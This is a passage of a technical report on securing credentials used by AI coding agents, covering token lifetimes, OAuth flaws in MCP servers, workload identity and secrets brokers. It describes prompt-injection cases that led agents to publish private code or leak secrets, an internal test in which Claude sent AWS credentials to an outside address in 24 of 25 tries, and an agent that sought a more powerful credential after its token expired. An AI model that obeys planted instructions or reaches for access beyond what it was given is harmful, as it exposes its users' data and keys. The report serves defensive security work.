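The subject and actor fields come from token exchange, an OAuth extension that Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define in *RFC 8693*. The agent's software sends the authorization server one token representing the developer and another representing the agent, and receives a new token that names both. The database's log can then show that the agent read three invoices on the developer's behalf. If the software sends only the developer's token, the new token names only her, and the agent's queries look the same as her own in the log.

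When one agent passes a job to another, another token exchange can add the new agent's name and keep the earlier agent's name as a record. Under the standard, however, services base access decisions only on the token's main fields and the current actor, so they can't refuse a request because an untrusted agent handled the job earlier. In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) says existing standards don't define a consistent way to name actors across different kinds of token or to identify each actor's type. McGuinness proposes a format for this, but it is still one person's draft.

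A single request that lists two permissions and two services asks for both permissions at both services, which can give an agent more access than it needs. For example, if a tax-fix agent requests read and write access to the issue tracker and the database together, it also requests permission to change invoices in the database. Making a separate request for each service avoids this.

Token exchange can also undermine short lifetimes. Revoking the original token doesn't automatically revoke the new one, which may also last longer. In one example in *RFC 8693*, a client exchanges a token with about ten minutes left for one that lasts an hour. Companies can also let clients exchange tokens without proving their identity, but then anyone with a stolen token can exchange it for others.

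### Tokens that need a private key

DPoP, the OAuth extension that binds a token to a private key, requires the client to send a signed proof with every request. *RFC 9449*, by Fett, Campbell and colleagues, specifies that the proof contains the request's method and address, the time, a unique ID and a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the token. The service checks the signature and confirms that the authorization server tied that key to the token. If a test script printed such a token into the agent's context, a thief couldn't use it without the key.

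DPoP works only if the service supports it. According to Fett and colleagues, a service without DPoP support would probably accept a key-bound token as an ordinary bearer token. Agents often lack this protection because MCP authorization issues bearer tokens by default, as Ganesan notes.

### How much a shorter lifetime helps

Let L be a token's lifetime and d the time between the leak and the attacker's first attempt to use the token. If the token leaks at a random moment, its remaining life is equally likely to be anything between zero and L. The attacker can use it only if more than d remains, so the share of leaked tokens that are still usable is 1 − d/L, or zero when d exceeds L.

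The table applies this to the 572 live secrets that the fleet of 1,000 coding agents leaks in a year.

| Attacker delay | One-hour tokens still usable | Ten-minute tokens still usable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 569 (99%) | 553 (97%) |
| Five minutes | 524 (92%) | 286 (50%) |
| 30 minutes | 286 (50%) | 0 |
| One day | 0 | 0 |

With static keys, nearly all 572 would still work after five minutes and about 423 after a month. Hour-long tokens therefore reduce the number of usable secrets by only 8% for an attacker who takes five minutes, but by much more for slower attackers. The fleet would also never accumulate old keys that still work.

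Attackers won't all wait the same time before using a leaked token. If half of the leaked tokens went to attackers who tried them after five minutes and the other half to attackers who tried them after a day, 262 of the hour-long tokens and 143 of the ten-minute ones would still be usable.

Expiry also limits what an attacker has time to do. The destructive part of Storm-3168's Azure attack took about seven minutes. An attacker who arrives after five minutes and needs another seven could finish with 80% of the hour-long tokens (about 458), but with none of the ten-minute ones. However, an attacker may need only seconds to create a new account, which can outlast the token.

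These figures assume that tokens leak as often as static keys, which nobody has measured. Developers have less reason to save a token in a configuration file if it expires in ten minutes, so leaks through code should be rarer. But an agent that works all day needs dozens of these tokens, so a script that prints credentials would print many more of them than it would with a static key.

The timing of leaks matters too. If an agent gets a new token just before running a script that prints it, the token leaks with almost its whole lifetime left. If all 572 tokens leaked that early, they would all still be usable five minutes later, even with ten-minute lifetimes. The formula also doesn't apply to services that accept only API keys or passwords.

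### Refresh tokens and the Salesloft Drift thefts

A program that runs for longer than its token lasts needs a way to get a new one. It typically uses a refresh token or another bootstrap credential, which lasts longer than the tokens it obtains. A thief who steals that credential can keep getting new tokens, so how long the thief has access depends on the longest-lasting credential stolen.

Suppose a share s of the fleet's leaks includes a refresh token that lasts for months. The usable share becomes s + (1 − s)(1 − d/L) when d is less than L, and s otherwise. If s is 10%, a one-day attacker can use about 57 of the 572 leaks instead of none. One of the agent skills that Chen and colleagues tested printed both its access token and its refresh token.

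The 2025 thefts from customers of Salesloft Drift are a large example. Drift, an AI chat agent for company websites, held OAuth tokens that connected it to its customers' Salesforce systems. According to The Record, the security company Mandiant found that an intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account from March to June. The intruder also got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and stole the customers' tokens.

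*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that attackers used stolen tokens to copy Salesforce data from at least August 8 to August 18. The stolen tokens included refresh tokens, and Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations, according to The Hacker News (2025). Access tokens usually expire within hours, so the refresh tokens probably allowed the attackers to continue for ten days.

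On August 20, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active access and refresh tokens for Salesforce. This protected hundreds of companies at once, which would have been impossible if each company had given Drift a password that only the company could change. But the attackers had also stolen tokens for Drift's email feature and used them on August 9 to read messages in a few Google Workspace accounts. Google confirmed this theft only on August 28, and then advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised.

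The attackers searched the Salesforce data for more credentials, including AWS keys and passwords. Revoking Drift's tokens didn't disable these, so each owner had to find and replace them. On August 20, Salesloft published a notice asking customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention that anyone had stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). A customer who relied on that notice had no reason to look for exposed keys until Google published its warning six days later.

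DPoP ties a refresh token to a program's private key only if the program has no credential of its own that it can keep secret, which is usually true of a program on a developer's laptop. A web service like Drift normally has such a credential and must present it to use a refresh token, so DPoP doesn't tie the token to a key. Requiring the credential adds little protection if the service stores it beside the tokens, because an intruder may take both.

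### Abuse before a token expires

An attacker who controls the agent doesn't need to steal its token. In the GitHub MCP case, a planted instruction led the agent to publish private code with a token it was allowed to use. A shorter lifetime would have helped only if the token had expired before the agent read the instruction.

DPoP doesn't prevent this either, because the agent's software would sign the request. Fett and colleagues discuss a similar problem with malicious scripts in a web page, which can use the page's key. With DPoP, they think the only defense is probably to prevent such scripts from running. A script could also make the client sign proofs with future dates, then send them to the attacker for later use. Services can block that by requiring each proof to include a recent, unpredictable value from the server.

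Ganesan's proposed design would keep the signing key in a separate program that refuses requests from any process it didn't start. On computers where the program can reliably identify which process sent a request, this would stop a malicious package from using the key, but a tricked agent could still misuse a service it is allowed to use.

Once a company notices misuse, the kind of token determines how quickly it can respond. A service can validate a self-contained token locally by checking its signature and expiry time. This is fast and works even if the authorization server is down, but the service will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires. With introspection, the service queries the authorization server to check whether the token is still active. If it does this on every request, revocation takes effect immediately, but each request takes longer and fails if the authorization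 server is unavailable.

When a company cuts off an agent at a random moment, the agent's last self-contained token stays valid for half its lifetime on average. That is five minutes for a ten-minute token and 30 minutes for an hour-long one, and 30 minutes is more than enough for a seven-minute attack.

Very short token lifetimes make agents less reliable. An agent that works for eight hours needs eight hour-long tokens or 48 ten-minute ones. If each token request has a hypothetical 99.9% chance of success and the software never retries, the agent would finish about 99% of its eight-hour runs without a failure using hour-long tokens, and about 95% using ten-minute ones. Retries would prevent many of these failures, but an outage at the authorization server could still stop every agent within minutes.

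An agent can also respond to an expired token by looking for a more powerful credential, as in Dhuri's experiment. With shorter lifetimes, agents encounter expired tokens more often unless their software renews them automatically.

### Login flaws in MCP servers

An attacker can sometimes get an authorization server to issue a valid token. OAuth sends the result of a login to a return address the client registered. Many kinds of clients connect to MCP servers, so many servers let clients register themselves automatically.

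An attacker can register a program with a return address they control, then send the developer a link to the genuine login page. If she approves the request, the authorization server sends a one-time code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token. Of the 119 OAuth servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 114 accepted any return address from an anonymous program. The attacker's token has its full lifetime left, so expiry protects the developer less than the formula suggests.

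The tests found 325 flaws. On 81 servers, programs could skip or weaken PKCE, a check that protects against intercepted codes. With PKCE, the program creates a random value and sends only a hash of it when the login begins. It must reveal the value to exchange the code, so a thief who has only the code can't use it. On 72 servers, the approval page didn't show the return address, so even a careful user couldn't have spotted a suspicious one.

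About two-thirds of the servers also logged in to another service on the user's behalf, which involves a second token that the server holds. Shortening the lifetime of the agent's token doesn't shorten the lifetime of the second one.

The 119 servers don't represent all 2,428 OAuth servers in the study. Zhou and colleagues tested only servers that offered automatic registration, which 46% of the OAuth servers did, so the registration flaw can't be as common among the rest. They also excluded 316 servers with strict company access controls, which are probably better protected. But OAuth flaws are common outside MCP too. In an earlier study they cite, 97 of 100 OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed.

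Some servers don't require a credential. *Exposed by Design* counted 106 of them among 464 servers, or 23%, in one scan in July 2026, well below the 41% that Zhou and colleagues found. The two studies found their servers through different sources, and many servers are short-lived. Three days after the July scan, 42% of the 464 were gone.

*Exposed by Design* gives more prominence to its much higher count of servers without OAuth, and in places calls them "unauthenticated". That label is misleading because they may still require an API key. The sample also makes OAuth look rarer than it is, because the study left out servers that rejected its first connection, as a server that enforces OAuth normally would.

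On the servers without any login, the study found 687 tools that, judging by their names and descriptions, let anyone run commands on the server's computer. Changing token lifetimes would not protect those machines, because no token is needed to reach them.

### How npm moved away from long-lived tokens

The main registry for JavaScript packages, npm, forced its users to give up long-lived credentials. Until October 2025, a developer could create a publishing token that never expired. GitHub, which runs npm, announced in *Strengthening npm security* (2025) that new publishing tokens would last seven days by default and 90 days at most. The next month, according to GitHub's *npm security update* (2025), it also applied the 90-day limit to existing tokens.

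On December 9, GitHub revoked all "classic" npm tokens, which were long-lived. Developers who log in by hand now get a two-hour session (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025).

The table uses the lifetime formula to show how different these limits are. For each npm token lifetime, it gives the number of usable credentials if all 572 of the fleet's leaked secrets had that lifetime and nobody revoked them.

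| Lifetime | After five minutes | After one day | After 31 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 548 | 0 | 0 |
| Seven days | 572 | 490 | 0 |
| 90 days | 572 | 566 | 375 |

The 90-day limit offers almost no protection in the first day. After a month, it leaves 375 credentials working, not far below the 423 static keys that would still work if only owners' revocations disabled them. Its main benefit is that no leaked publishing token can keep working for years.

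Truffle Security's 2026 scan found that all but one of the leaked npm tokens had stopped working, which is consistent with that benefit. The company took the tokens from code published by August 2025. By the time of the test, GitHub had revoked every classic token, and the older publishing tokens had expired. GitHub may have revoked many of the leaked tokens individually before then, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the new limits.

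Socket, a security company, calls the removal of classic tokens one of the most disruptive npm changes in recent memory. GitHub had planned to revoke the tokens on November 19 but did so 20 days later. Compatibility problems in November mainly affected users of two older versions of Yarn, a program for installing packages, and GitHub temporarily restored the login method they relied on. Neither Socket nor GitHub counts the releases that failed or the hours developers spent on repairs, so the disruption can't be weighed against the thefts that the change prevented.

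The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, warns maintainers that the 90-day limit on publishing tokens requires regular rotation. A team with 20 tokens would have to replace about 81 a year, or one every four or five days. If it misses one, an automated release will fail.

Programs that publish releases automatically can't complete the second login check that npm asks of people, so npm lets some tokens skip it. Until July 2026, someone who stole one of these tokens could use it to create new tokens or add another maintainer to a package, and so keep access after the stolen token expired. GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) says these actions now require a person to complete the check. GitHub also plans to stop tokens that skip the check from publishing directly, starting in January 2027.

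GitHub wants automated releases to use trusted publishing, in which a release job gets a short-lived token by showing which repository and workflow it runs in. At first, each package could have only one trusted publishing configuration. Maintainers with separate workflows for test and final releases had to find a workaround or keep a long-lived token for the workflows it didn't cover, according to GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026). GitHub removed that limit in September 2026.

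A month later, The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026) reported a weakness in how npm decides which repositories to trust. If a project gave up its repository's name, someone else could claim the name and potentially publish as that project. GitHub now cancels any trusted link that goes 48 hours without being validated. Short-lived tokens would not have stopped such an attacker, because npm would have accepted the new repository as the real one.

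## Workload identity

With trusted publishing, a release job gets its npm token without presenting a stored secret, because GitHub confirms the job's identity. Most programs that use short-lived tokens have no service to do this for them. The tax-fix agent's software, for example, needs a stored bootstrap credential to request its first ten-minute token. Moving that credential to an encrypted vault doesn't remove the need for a stored credential, because the software then needs one to open the vault.

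Workload identity replaces stored secrets with evidence about the running program. A trusted service verifies where the program is running and how it started, a check called attestation, and then issues it a short-lived credential.

### How SPIFFE and SPIRE identify a program

SPIFFE is an open standard for naming programs and for the documents that prove those names. SPIRE is free software that issues the documents. A company runs a central SPIRE server and installs a helper program on each machine. (SPIRE calls the helper an "agent", but it has nothing to do with AI.)

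Suppose the company runs the tax-fix agent on a virtual machine in Amazon's cloud. An administrator first registers a name for it, such as `spiffe://acme.example/tax-fix`, and lists the properties a process must have to receive that name. These might be a certain group of machines, a certain user account and a certain container image. The rest is automatic:

1. The helper proves which machine it is on. It gets a signed description of the virtual machine from Amazon and sends it to the SPIRE server, which checks the signature and gives the helper its own credential.
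2. The agent's software connects to the helper over a channel that exists only on that machine, and presents nothing. The helper asks the operating system which process is on the other end and compares its properties with the registered ones.
3. If they match, the helper hands over an identity document, usually a certificate with a private key. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and the helper replaces it well before it expires.

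The agent's software can then log in to any database that trusts the SPIRE server's signing key. There is no password to leak or rotate. The company must instead trust Amazon's signature, the machine's operating system and the SPIRE server. An intruder who controls that server can issue identities that impersonate any program.

The check is only as strict as the registered properties. If the entry lists only a user account, every program running under that account qualifies, including a test script the agent starts or a malicious package it installs. Requiring a particular executable file may not exclude the package. Many agents and packages run inside the same interpreter, such as Node.js, so the helper may detect the same file for both.

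### Cloud federation and its trust rules

A company can also let its cloud provider accept identity statements from an outside service, an arrangement called federation. Suppose the tax-fix agent runs as a job on GitHub Actions and the invoice database is on AWS. GitHub has offered signed identity statements for such jobs since 2021, using OpenID Connect (OIDC), a login standard built on OAuth.

The job asks GitHub for a signed statement of the job's origin. The statement names the issuer (GitHub), the audience (the service that should accept the statement) and the subject, which by default includes the repository and often the branch. The job sends the statement to AWS, which checks the signature against GitHub's public key and compares the fields with a trust rule that the company attached to a role. If both checks pass, AWS returns temporary credentials for the role. According to Datadog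 Security Labs' *No keys attached* (2023), the statement expires in less than five minutes. The AWS credentials can last up to 12 hours.

The trust rule decides who gets in. Tafani-Dereeper (2024), in *Abusing misconfigured OIDC authentication in cloud environments*, loosens one rule step by step. Applied to a company whose GitHub organization is called "acme", the steps look like this:

| Subject that the rule accepts | Jobs that can use the role |
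|---|---|
| `repo:acme/invoicing:ref:refs/heads/main` | Jobs on the main branch of the invoicing repository |
| `repo:acme/invoicing:*` | Jobs on any branch of that repository |
| `repo:acme/*` | Jobs in any of the company's repositories |
| `repo:acme*` | Also jobs in a stranger's organization called "acme-tools" |
| Anything | Any job on GitHub |

The second rule is risky with a coding agent because the agent can push a branch, and a job on that branch may run a script the agent has just changed. That script could use the role before anyone reviewed it. Under the first rule, a colleague would have to merge the change into the main branch before the script could use the role.

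A rule can accept more jobs than its code suggests. Datadog Security Labs found that a role belonging to the British government's digital service accepted jobs from any repository on GitHub. The code for the role listed a subject check and an audience check under the same label. Terraform, which processed the code, kept only the last entry and dropped the subject check. The researchers could read private repositories that the government had copied to AWS, and could have changed the copies. The government fixed the rule within 26 hours and found no sign that anyone else had used it. It said the copies were only backups, so an attacker could not have altered its websites immediately.

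The researchers found this case by collecting more than 500 role identifiers, from over 275 AWS accounts, in public GitHub workflows and trying each one. Tafani-Dereeper, who took part in the research, says "dozens" of roles were open. If all of those were among the 500 tested, at least one role in 20 was open to anyone on GitHub. The sample covers only roles whose identifiers were public, and the owners of those roles may have been less careful than most. In *Identifying vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions & AWS OIDC Configurations*, Rijal, Nipper and Emek found the same mistake at several organizations, including in AWS's own repositories.

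Since June 2025, AWS has refused to create a role with no subject check for GitHub jobs. Older roles keep whatever rule they had.

### Rules that trust an abandoned name

Even an exact rule can let an outsider in if someone else takes over the name it uses. When a company gives up its GitHub name, someone else can claim it after a waiting period, create a repository with the same name as the old one, and get identity statements with the same subject. npm's trusted publishing had the same weakness.

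*Sub:jugation* (Skverer, 2026) provides the best measurement of how often cloud identities trust GitHub names that anyone can claim. Using data from Astrix's customers, Skverer took the AWS and Azure identities that trust GitHub jobs and checked whether the GitHub names in their rules still existed. In AWS, 14% of the names were free to claim, and in Azure 24% were, though some may be typing errors that never worked. About 8% of the identities trusted such a name. On average, more than 12 identities trusted each abandoned name, which suggests that companies close a project on GitHub and forget to remove its cloud access.

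An attacker also needs the identifier of a role that trusts the name. Skverer searched public workflows and found about 10,300 that log in to a major cloud provider. The identifier was readable in 29% of the Google Cloud workflows and 22% of the AWS workflows, but only 1% of the Azure workflows. Azure's abandoned names may therefore be harder to exploit, even though they are more common.

Skverer estimates that eight exploitable identities appear each month by multiplying about 60 newly abandoned names by the 13% of workflows with readable identifiers. The estimate assumes that abandoned projects reveal their identifiers as often as others do. The post also contains at least one arithmetic error, converting 300 new workflows a day to about a million a year instead of about 110,000.

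Skverer reported the problem to GitHub in February 2025. GitHub (2026) responded by adding permanent ID numbers to the subject, so that a new owner of an old name gets a different subject. The first version joined the name and number with a hyphen, as in "acme-123". But GitHub allows hyphens in names, so a stranger could register an organization called "acme-123" and get the same subject as the real company. BoostSecurity Labs' *Sleeper Squats* reports that a researcher noticed this within hours of the April 2026 announcement. GitHub withdrew the feature the next day and later reissued it with an @ sign, which names can't contain. BoostSecurity Labs knows of no one who was harmed.

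The new format is the default for repositories created after July 15, 2026. A stranger who claims an abandoned name today and creates a new repository should therefore get a subject that doesn't match the old rule. This protection would not work if the stranger could instead rename an older repository that still uses the old format.

Existing repositories keep the old format unless their owners switch. The British Ministry of Justice's *OIDC immutable subjects* warns staff that any repository that switches needs matching changes to its trust rules in Microsoft's cloud. Without them, the job can't log in. On AWS, an administrator in a hurry might get the job working again with `repo:acme*`, which accepts both formats but also accepts the stranger's "acme-tools".

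### Malware on the same machine

Attestation confirms that a request comes from the right machine or job. Malware that runs there can make the same request.

On May 28, 2026, someone published 14 malicious npm packages within four hours, most with names that resembled tools for the OpenSearch and Elasticsearch search engines. Microsoft found that the malware ran as soon as a developer or build server installed a package. It was built to contact AWS's metadata service, an internal address where programs on a virtual machine can get the machine's temporary credentials. With those credentials, it could switch to other roles and read AWS's store of secrets in more than 16 regions. Microsoft inferred this behavior from the malware's code and gives no count of victims.

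The malware can keep requesting temporary credentials until someone removes it. After that, any it has stolen expire within hours, but database passwords it read from the store keep working until their owners change them. AWS has a stricter version of the metadata service that requires programs to open a session first, but the malware can do that too.

GitHub jobs have a similar weak point. GitHub puts an address and a token in the job's environment, and the job uses them to request its signed statement. To test roles in bulk, Datadog Security Labs had one of its own jobs print both values, disguised so that GitHub wouldn't hide them. The job then stayed idle for up to six hours while a script used the values to request new statements. In the "Comment and Control" attack, prompt injection made agents on GitHub Actions reveal secrets from their environment. Federation would have removed any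 stored cloud keys from that environment, but an attacker who obtained the address and token could have requested statements in the job's name while the job was still running.

A company can reduce this risk by installing packages in a separate container that can't reach the metadata service. Microsoft also recommends turning off the scripts that npm packages run during installation. Neither measure helps if the agent itself follows a malicious instruction, because the identity belongs to the agent.

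### What the identity leaves out

Attestation verifies which code is running, which for an ordinary program is nearly enough to predict what it will do. An agent runs the same code whether it is fixing a tax bug or obeying an instruction hidden in a customer's email, so attestation gives the same result in both cases. The model also often runs on another company's computers, which the check doesn't cover.

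Cloud federation has the same limitation. An agent job that starts when a stranger opens an issue normally runs from the repository's main branch, and so does the job that releases new software. The two jobs can have the same subject, so even the strictest rule in the table would admit both. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) points out that GitHub's statement also identifies the workflow. A rule that checks the workflow can separate the two jobs, but it can't check what the issue instructed the agent to do.

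The difficulty grows when one process serves many people. Suppose 300 account managers use one invoicing assistant, and each may see only the invoices of 50 customers whom no other manager handles. The assistant's process has a single identity, which must have access to the invoices of all 15,000 customers. If the database checks only that identity, the assistant's own code must restrict each manager to her customers' invoices, and a prompt injection could bypass that restriction. The database also needs evidence of which manager is making the request, such as a token from a token exchange.

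The Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant, or ID-JAG, is one proposal for supplying it, and combines token exchange with a signed assertion. When the developer logs in through her company's identity provider (the service that handles employees' logins), the agent's software receives proof of the login, which it sends to the provider with a request for access to the issue tracker. If company policy allows it, the provider returns an assertion that names the developer and the agent's application and is valid only for the tracker. The tracker's authorization server exchanges the assertion for an access token. The company therefore decides which applications an agent can reach, and the developer no longer has to approve each connection.

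Ganesan wrote in November 2026 that business identity providers had adopted ID-JAG for agents and that MCP used it for access that companies manage centrally. But ID-JAG depends on the user's login session and carries no evidence about the agent's key or the machine it runs on. Workload identity covers the machine but has no way to represent a human approver. Ganesan would combine the two by sending the agent's own proof with the user's. Even then, the tracker could identify the user and the program making the request, but could not verify that the request serves the task the user assigned.

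Standards bodies are working on parts of the problem. In 2024 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many internet standards, set up a working group called WIMSE on how programs identify themselves across different clouds and companies. People have also submitted IETF drafts on identity for AI agents, but anyone can submit a draft, and it has no official standing unless the IETF adopts it. In February 2026, the American standards agency NIST published a concept paper for a project on applying existing standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents. NIST published the paper for comment, and it sets no requirements.

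### Microsoft Entra Agent ID

Microsoft released Entra Agent ID for general use in 2026. It gives each agent its own identity in a company's directory, so administrators can see and disable agents separately from people and ordinary programs. Each agent can have a human sponsor, and Microsoft offers a workflow that transfers the sponsorship when that person leaves, which addresses one cause of orphaned accounts.

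The identities come from a template called a blueprint. Datadog Security Labs' *Entra Agent ID* (2026) explains that one blueprint can have up to 250 agent identities in each tenant, and that only the blueprint can hold a credential. To act as an agent, the software presents the blueprint's credential and names the agent. Microsoft returns an intermediate token, which the software exchanges for one that carries the agent's permissions. One page of Microsoft's documentation says that each agent has its own credentials, but another says that agents have none, which matches Datadog Security Labs' tests.

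How much this improves on a stored password depends on the blueprint's credential, which can be a managed identity, a certificate, or a client secret. A managed identity is Azure's form of workload identity and involves no stored secret. Microsoft recommends managed identities or certificates for agents in production and client secrets only for development and testing. Datadog's alert *Azure agent identity authenticated with a client secret* flags any such login by an agent on Azure's AI service as a possible attack.

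A blueprint secret is more dangerous than an ordinary one because it works for every agent made from the blueprint. If a software company offers a blueprint to its customers, the same secret also works in their tenants. Datadog Security Labs demonstrated this in a scenario it built. An attacker took over an administrator's account in a parent company's tenant and added a secret to a blueprint. No agents in that tenant used the blueprint, but one in a subsidiary's tenant did, and it was allowed to issue temporary passes to locked-out employees. The attacker logged in as that agent, issued a pass for the subsidiary's top administrator and took control of the subsidiary's tenant.

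The customer can do little to prevent this. It cannot see a third-party blueprint's credentials in its own tenant, and the login records show a secret only after someone has used it. Datadog Security Labs suggests recreating the blueprint locally where possible, and otherwise giving its agents only permissions that the customer would give the supplier directly.

Microsoft bars agents from some of the most powerful roles, including the top administrator role, but not all of them. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) found no restriction on making an agent an Owner of Azure resources, which lets the agent delete them.

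The system's newness has also caused mistakes. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a flaw in the role Microsoft created for managing agents. Agent identities are a special kind of service principal, but the role's permission to change their owners also worked on other service principals. Someone with the role could become the owner of a powerful application, add a secret and log in as it. Silverfort reported this on March 1, 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it on April 9.

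Silverfort, which sells identity security, found at least one privileged service principal in about 99% of its customers' tenants, so nearly all of them had something worth taking over. Few tenants had assigned the new role to anyone yet. Slightly more than half used agent identities, and almost half of those had over 100. The fix doesn't affect the attack scenario Datadog Security Labs published in June, because the role is meant to allow adding credentials to blueprints.

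Investigators may also struggle to see that an agent was involved. In *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, Graeber had an agent add a secret to another blueprint in May 2026, and the audit log labeled the agent "notAgentic". To confirm that it was an agent, an investigator would have to look up the account in the directory or match the entry with two other logs, partly by comparing times. Microsoft may have since corrected the label.

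### Laptops and outside services

The developer in the original example runs her agent on a laptop, where workload identity works poorly. No cloud provider can prove the laptop's identity. A security chip can provide that proof if the laptop has one and the company has enrolled it. Identifying the process is harder, because the agent, the web browser and any malware usually run under the developer's user account, and she can install or change programs. SPIRE can use a one-time token to admit a machine that has no other proof of identity, but someone has to deliver that token, and it can leak on the way.

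Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026) says that a blueprint in Entra Agent ID can't be a "public client", OAuth's term for a program that can't keep a secret, such as one on a laptop. This rules out the simplest setup for a laptop, so a company using Entra has to either run a service that holds the blueprint's credential or put the credential on the laptop, where a thief can copy it.

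The service a workload connects to must also support workload identity. AWS accepts GitHub's statements because both companies built support for them, but many outside services accept only an API key. *Establishing Workload Identity for Zero Trust CI/CD* says that the big cloud providers have no common standard for federation, so a company that uses three of them must write and check three kinds of trust rule.

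### How many of the fleet's credentials it could replace

Nobody has measured what share of agents' credentials workload identity could replace. GitGuardian's breakdown of the working secrets in MCP configuration files gives a rough idea. PostgreSQL connection strings made up 14% of those secrets, and the major cloud providers let programs log in to their managed PostgreSQL databases with a cloud identity. Google API keys made up another 19%. Many Google services accept federated credentials, although some of those keys may be for services that don't.

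The table applies these shares to the 572 live credentials that the fleet of 1,000 agents leaks each year. The 80% in the last row is invented, to show what wider support from outside services could achieve.

| Credentials replaced | Live leaks left, all agents in the cloud | Live leaks left, half on laptops |
|---|---|---|
| Database passwords (14%) | 492 | 532 |
| Database passwords and Google API keys (33%) | 383 | 478 |
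| 80% of all credentials | 114 | 343 |

These counts leave out temporary credentials, which can still leak through the agent's context but expire within hours.

The company also takes on new risks. If it uses Entra Agent ID in a single tenant, 1,000 agents need at least four blueprints, and one leaked blueprint secret could expose a quarter of them. If it uses federation and its agents rely on 200 cloud roles, Skverer's 8% would mean 16 roles that trust an abandoned GitHub name. The company can find those roles by checking each name in its trust rules against GitHub, but it may never learn that someone has copied a key.

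## Secrets brokering

Workload identity doesn't help with a service that accepts only an API key or a password. A company can store that secret in a vault or a secrets broker. A vault sends the secret to an authorized program on request. A broker keeps the secret, uses it on the program's behalf and returns only the result.

A vault is often enough for ordinary software, which uses a password the same way every time. But when an agent fetches a password from a vault, the password may end up in its context. AWS's *Use secrets safely with AI Coding Agents* warns that an agent with shell access can request a secret from Amazon's own vault and receive it as plain text. AWS offers a skill that instructs the agent to write a reference to the secret instead, and a wrapper program that fills in the real value when a command runs. AWS calls this "a best-effort defense, not a security boundary" and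 says it can't prevent every bypass.

### One request through a broker

Suppose the tax-fix agent needs the correct tax rate for a customer, and the outside service that publishes the rates accepts only an API key. With a broker, the request goes through these steps:

1. The agent writes an ordinary web request to the rate service, with a placeholder such as `{{secret:tax-rates}}` in place of the key. Its sandbox has no direct route to the internet, so the request goes to the broker.
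2. The broker identifies the agent, for example from a session token or by attestation.
3. It checks that this agent may use this secret at this address and for this kind of request.
4. It replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request over an encrypted connection.
5. When the reply arrives, the broker removes the key if the text contains it, logs the request without the key and passes the reply to the agent.

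Scarab's *Using Secrets in Agents* documents a similar sequence in an open-source project. Scarab checks that the agent has the right to use the named secret, then looks for prior approval for that secret, tool and host. It inserts the value only after both checks pass, and it never logs the value.

Some brokers don't need a placeholder. In a ZenML demonstration, an agent requests a page from a mock wiki without a token, and a proxy adds the login header on the way. The proxy's log records the added header.

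Web requests are normally encrypted from the program to the service, so a broker has to decrypt them before it can add a key. This usually means making the sandbox trust the broker's certificate. The broker can then read everything the agent sends to that service, including customers' data.

This arrangement stops most accidental leaks by agents. A test script that prints its settings now prints a placeholder, so the model provider receives a placeholder too. If the agent commits its configuration file or saves a command in a transcript, the copy is useless to a thief. A malicious package that searches the sandbox finds no key. The rate service doesn't have to change, because it receives an ordinary request and key.

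Brokering also makes rotation easier. With OneCLI, a gateway of this kind, an administrator replaces a key in one place and every agent uses the new one. The administrator can also use the broker's log to see which agents depend on a key, information that owners of leaked keys often can't get. The log won't include a nightly backup script that uses its own copy of the key.

A proxy that only writes web headers can't log in to the invoice database, because a database login is not a web request. The broker for this database would have to log in itself and relay the agent's queries.

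### Where the real key stops

Products that promise to hide keys from agents differ in how close the key gets to the agent. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes a proxy that runs on the developer's computer but outside the agent's sandbox. The proxy decides whether a request matches a declared service, which header to write and what value to put in it. The agent sees only a dummy value such as "proxy-managed". This works on a laptop, where workload identity is weakest.

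Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company redesigned its hosted agents. At first, code written by its model, Claude, ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic now keeps OAuth tokens in a vault outside the sandbox where the code runs. When Claude calls an MCP tool, a proxy receives a token that identifies the session, fetches the service's credential from the vault and makes the call. Anthropic did not want to rely on narrower tokens alone, because that means guessing what a model can't do with a limited token, and models keep improving.

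For Git, Anthropic instead connects each repository's token to the sandbox's copy of the repository during setup, and says the agent never handles the token. Git ordinarily stores a token in the repository's address in a plain file that any command can read. In the post, Anthropic doesn't explain how it avoids this.

NVIDIA (2026) advertises that its OpenShell software never lets agents see real keys. For calls to the model, a router removes any credential the sandbox supplies and adds the real one. But OpenShell injects credentials for other services into the sandbox when creating it, so programs there may be able to read them.

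Two open-source tools keep secrets out of the model's context but do little else to protect them. One, secretsh, inserts keys into commands as they start. According to its documentation, the command itself receives the key, and the file holding the keys has no protection. The other, OpenClaw, can store a secret without showing it to the model, but it keeps the value unencrypted in a database file. The file's permissions stop other users of the computer from reading it, but a command that the agent runs under the same account can read it unless a sandbox prevents that.

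| Design | Can the key enter the model's context? | Can programs the agent runs read it? |
|---|---|---|
| Vault that returns the secret | Yes | Yes |
| secretsh | Not normally | Yes |
| OpenClaw's store | Not normally | Possibly |
| NVIDIA OpenShell, services other than the model | No, according to NVIDIA | Possibly |
| Docker's proxy, default settings | No | No |
| Anthropic's proxy for MCP tools | No | No |

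An internal test at Anthropic shows how easily an agent can leak credentials it can read. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that in February 2026, a researcher tricked an employee into starting Claude Code with a harmful prompt. Among routine setup steps, the prompt asked Claude to read the AWS credentials file and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so the model's defenses had nothing unusual to detect.

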